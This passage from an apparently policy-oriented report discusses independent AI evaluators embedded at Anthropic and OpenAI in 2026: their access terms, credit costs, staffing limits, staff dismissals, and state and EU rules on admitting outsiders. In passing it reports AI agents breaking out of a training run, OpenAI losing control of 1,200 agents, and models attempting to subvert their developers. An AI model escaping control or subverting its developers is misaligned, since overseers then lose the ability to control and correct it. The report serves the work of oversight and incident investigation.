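| Eight-week investigation, small team | 3 (assumed) | 8 weeks | 120 |
| Eight-week investigation, larger team | 6 (assumed) | 8 weeks | 240 |
| Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | About 520 |

At $22,000 a day, the small team would use about $2.7 million in credits and the larger one $5.3 million. Both figures are probably too high, because the investigators at OpenAI had to fit so much automated reading into six days, and a team with eight weeks could read more of the transcripts itself. A developer could reserve the credits for the small team in advance and agree on who can release more credits.

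### Who the embedded evaluators are

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators could start working on an incident without waiting for passes, laptops or introductions.

In October, METR was the only evaluator with employee-level access at Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and was talking to Hugging Face.

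OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Offices, laptops and internal tools comparable to those of the company's risk staff | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Faculty, at Anthropic | Details unsettled when Anthropic named it in September | Unsettled at that time |
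| SecureBio, at Anthropic | One chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, flagged behaviour and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR, at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Report to follow |
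| Transluce, at OpenAI | Selected models and OpenAI's alignment tests, for six weeks | Cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to an incident role, because Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about incidents. Press accounts of the terms mention no duty to call METR when an alert comes in. METR's staff might hear about an incident from a colleague at the next desk, but the company should not rely on that.

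OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluators give none of them an obvious role in a new incident. METR can set its own priorities within one training run, but it would need a new agreement to investigate agents that broke out from a different run. OpenAI also intends to have METR assess its monitoring more broadly, though they had not agreed on the scope. thezvi points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and that METR had asked to analyse internal incidents. Apollo will look for past attempts by models to subvert their developers during internal use, which could uncover an old incident.

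Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the terms allow much less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's staff messages on Slack. If an employee outside the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

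Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes. But under the same rule, Wijk and colleagues would have needed OpenAI's confirmation before reporting what its researchers said about earlier message boards, because they could not establish it from the July transcripts. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

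Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for giving each assessor different terms and different amounts of time. Different terms make sense for different jobs, since Goodfire needs to see inside a model and Transluce needs test results. OpenAI's failure to ask any of the four assessors to be on call for the next incident is harder to defend, because it had just lost control of 1,200 agents.

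Staff may also hesitate to answer outside investigators' questions after watching the dispute over dismissals at OpenAI. The company dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. thezvi reports that all three had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right about the dismissals. A written promise that staff may speak freely to named evaluators during an incident would help, and OpenAI could issue one in a day.

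### Too few people to call

Only a few small organisations do this work, and most are nonprofits. In autumn 2026, METR was embedded at Anthropic, investigating that company's incidents, while also preparing to assess OpenAI's training run. It had just finished 11 weeks of work on the pace of Anthropic's research. A serious incident at a third company would have forced it to put some of its current work aside.

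Sending three people to a company for six days after each of the 44 incidents that METR documented would take 792 person-days, or about six months of full-time work for six people. Many of those incidents were presumably too minor to justify a visit. A good evaluator would soon run out of staff if companies called about every incident, so the triggers for calling have to protect its time as well as the public.

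Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He notes that large banks get teams of resident examiners, and he expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is probably right about auditing a whole company, but an incident is a narrower subject. Three people learned a great deal about one incident in six days, although they had to rely on unreliable AI analysts.

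More money would help evaluators hire. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but it now gets its credits free. If it had to buy them, the credits for 13 eight-week investigations by six people would cost about $69 million at the rate used in the OpenAI investigation, leaving very little for salaries.

Companies have power over evaluators who rely on free credits and voluntary access. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argues that the August report should not be called independent, because OpenAI could have withdrawn access or credits, or invited nobody the next time. OpenAI did invite METR back after METR's report contradicted OpenAI's explanation of the attack, so criticism does not always end the relationship. But OpenAI concedes that the new assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed, and METR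 had no way to insist on a broader one.

Even a cooperative company can refuse particular requests. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic denied a small number of METR's requests for data during the 11-week assessment. Developers could give up some control over an investigation by paying into a common fund managed by an outside trustee. An evaluator could then buy computing and hire people without asking the company under investigation, though it would still need that company to grant it access.

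### Whether anyone has to admit outsiders

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to CNBC, it encourages companies to partner with an outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI goes further in a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, saying it "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". The accord is voluntary, so a company that kept every evaluator out during an incident might be embarrassed but would face no penalty under it.

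Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act gives an independent evaluator a right to enter the company, though SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Federal law could weaken these rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden much state law, and doubts that it was clearly better than passing no bill.

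The EU comes closest to requiring outside help, because the European Commission can send in independent experts when, for example, its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. But the Commission decides when to do so. The AI Act also exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, so a developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover an unreleased model like the main one in the Hugging Face attack.

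A company that wants to bind itself can use California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer's framework said when it would call in outside help and promised to admit a named evaluator within three days, the state's attorney general could sue it for breaking that promise. The company could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.
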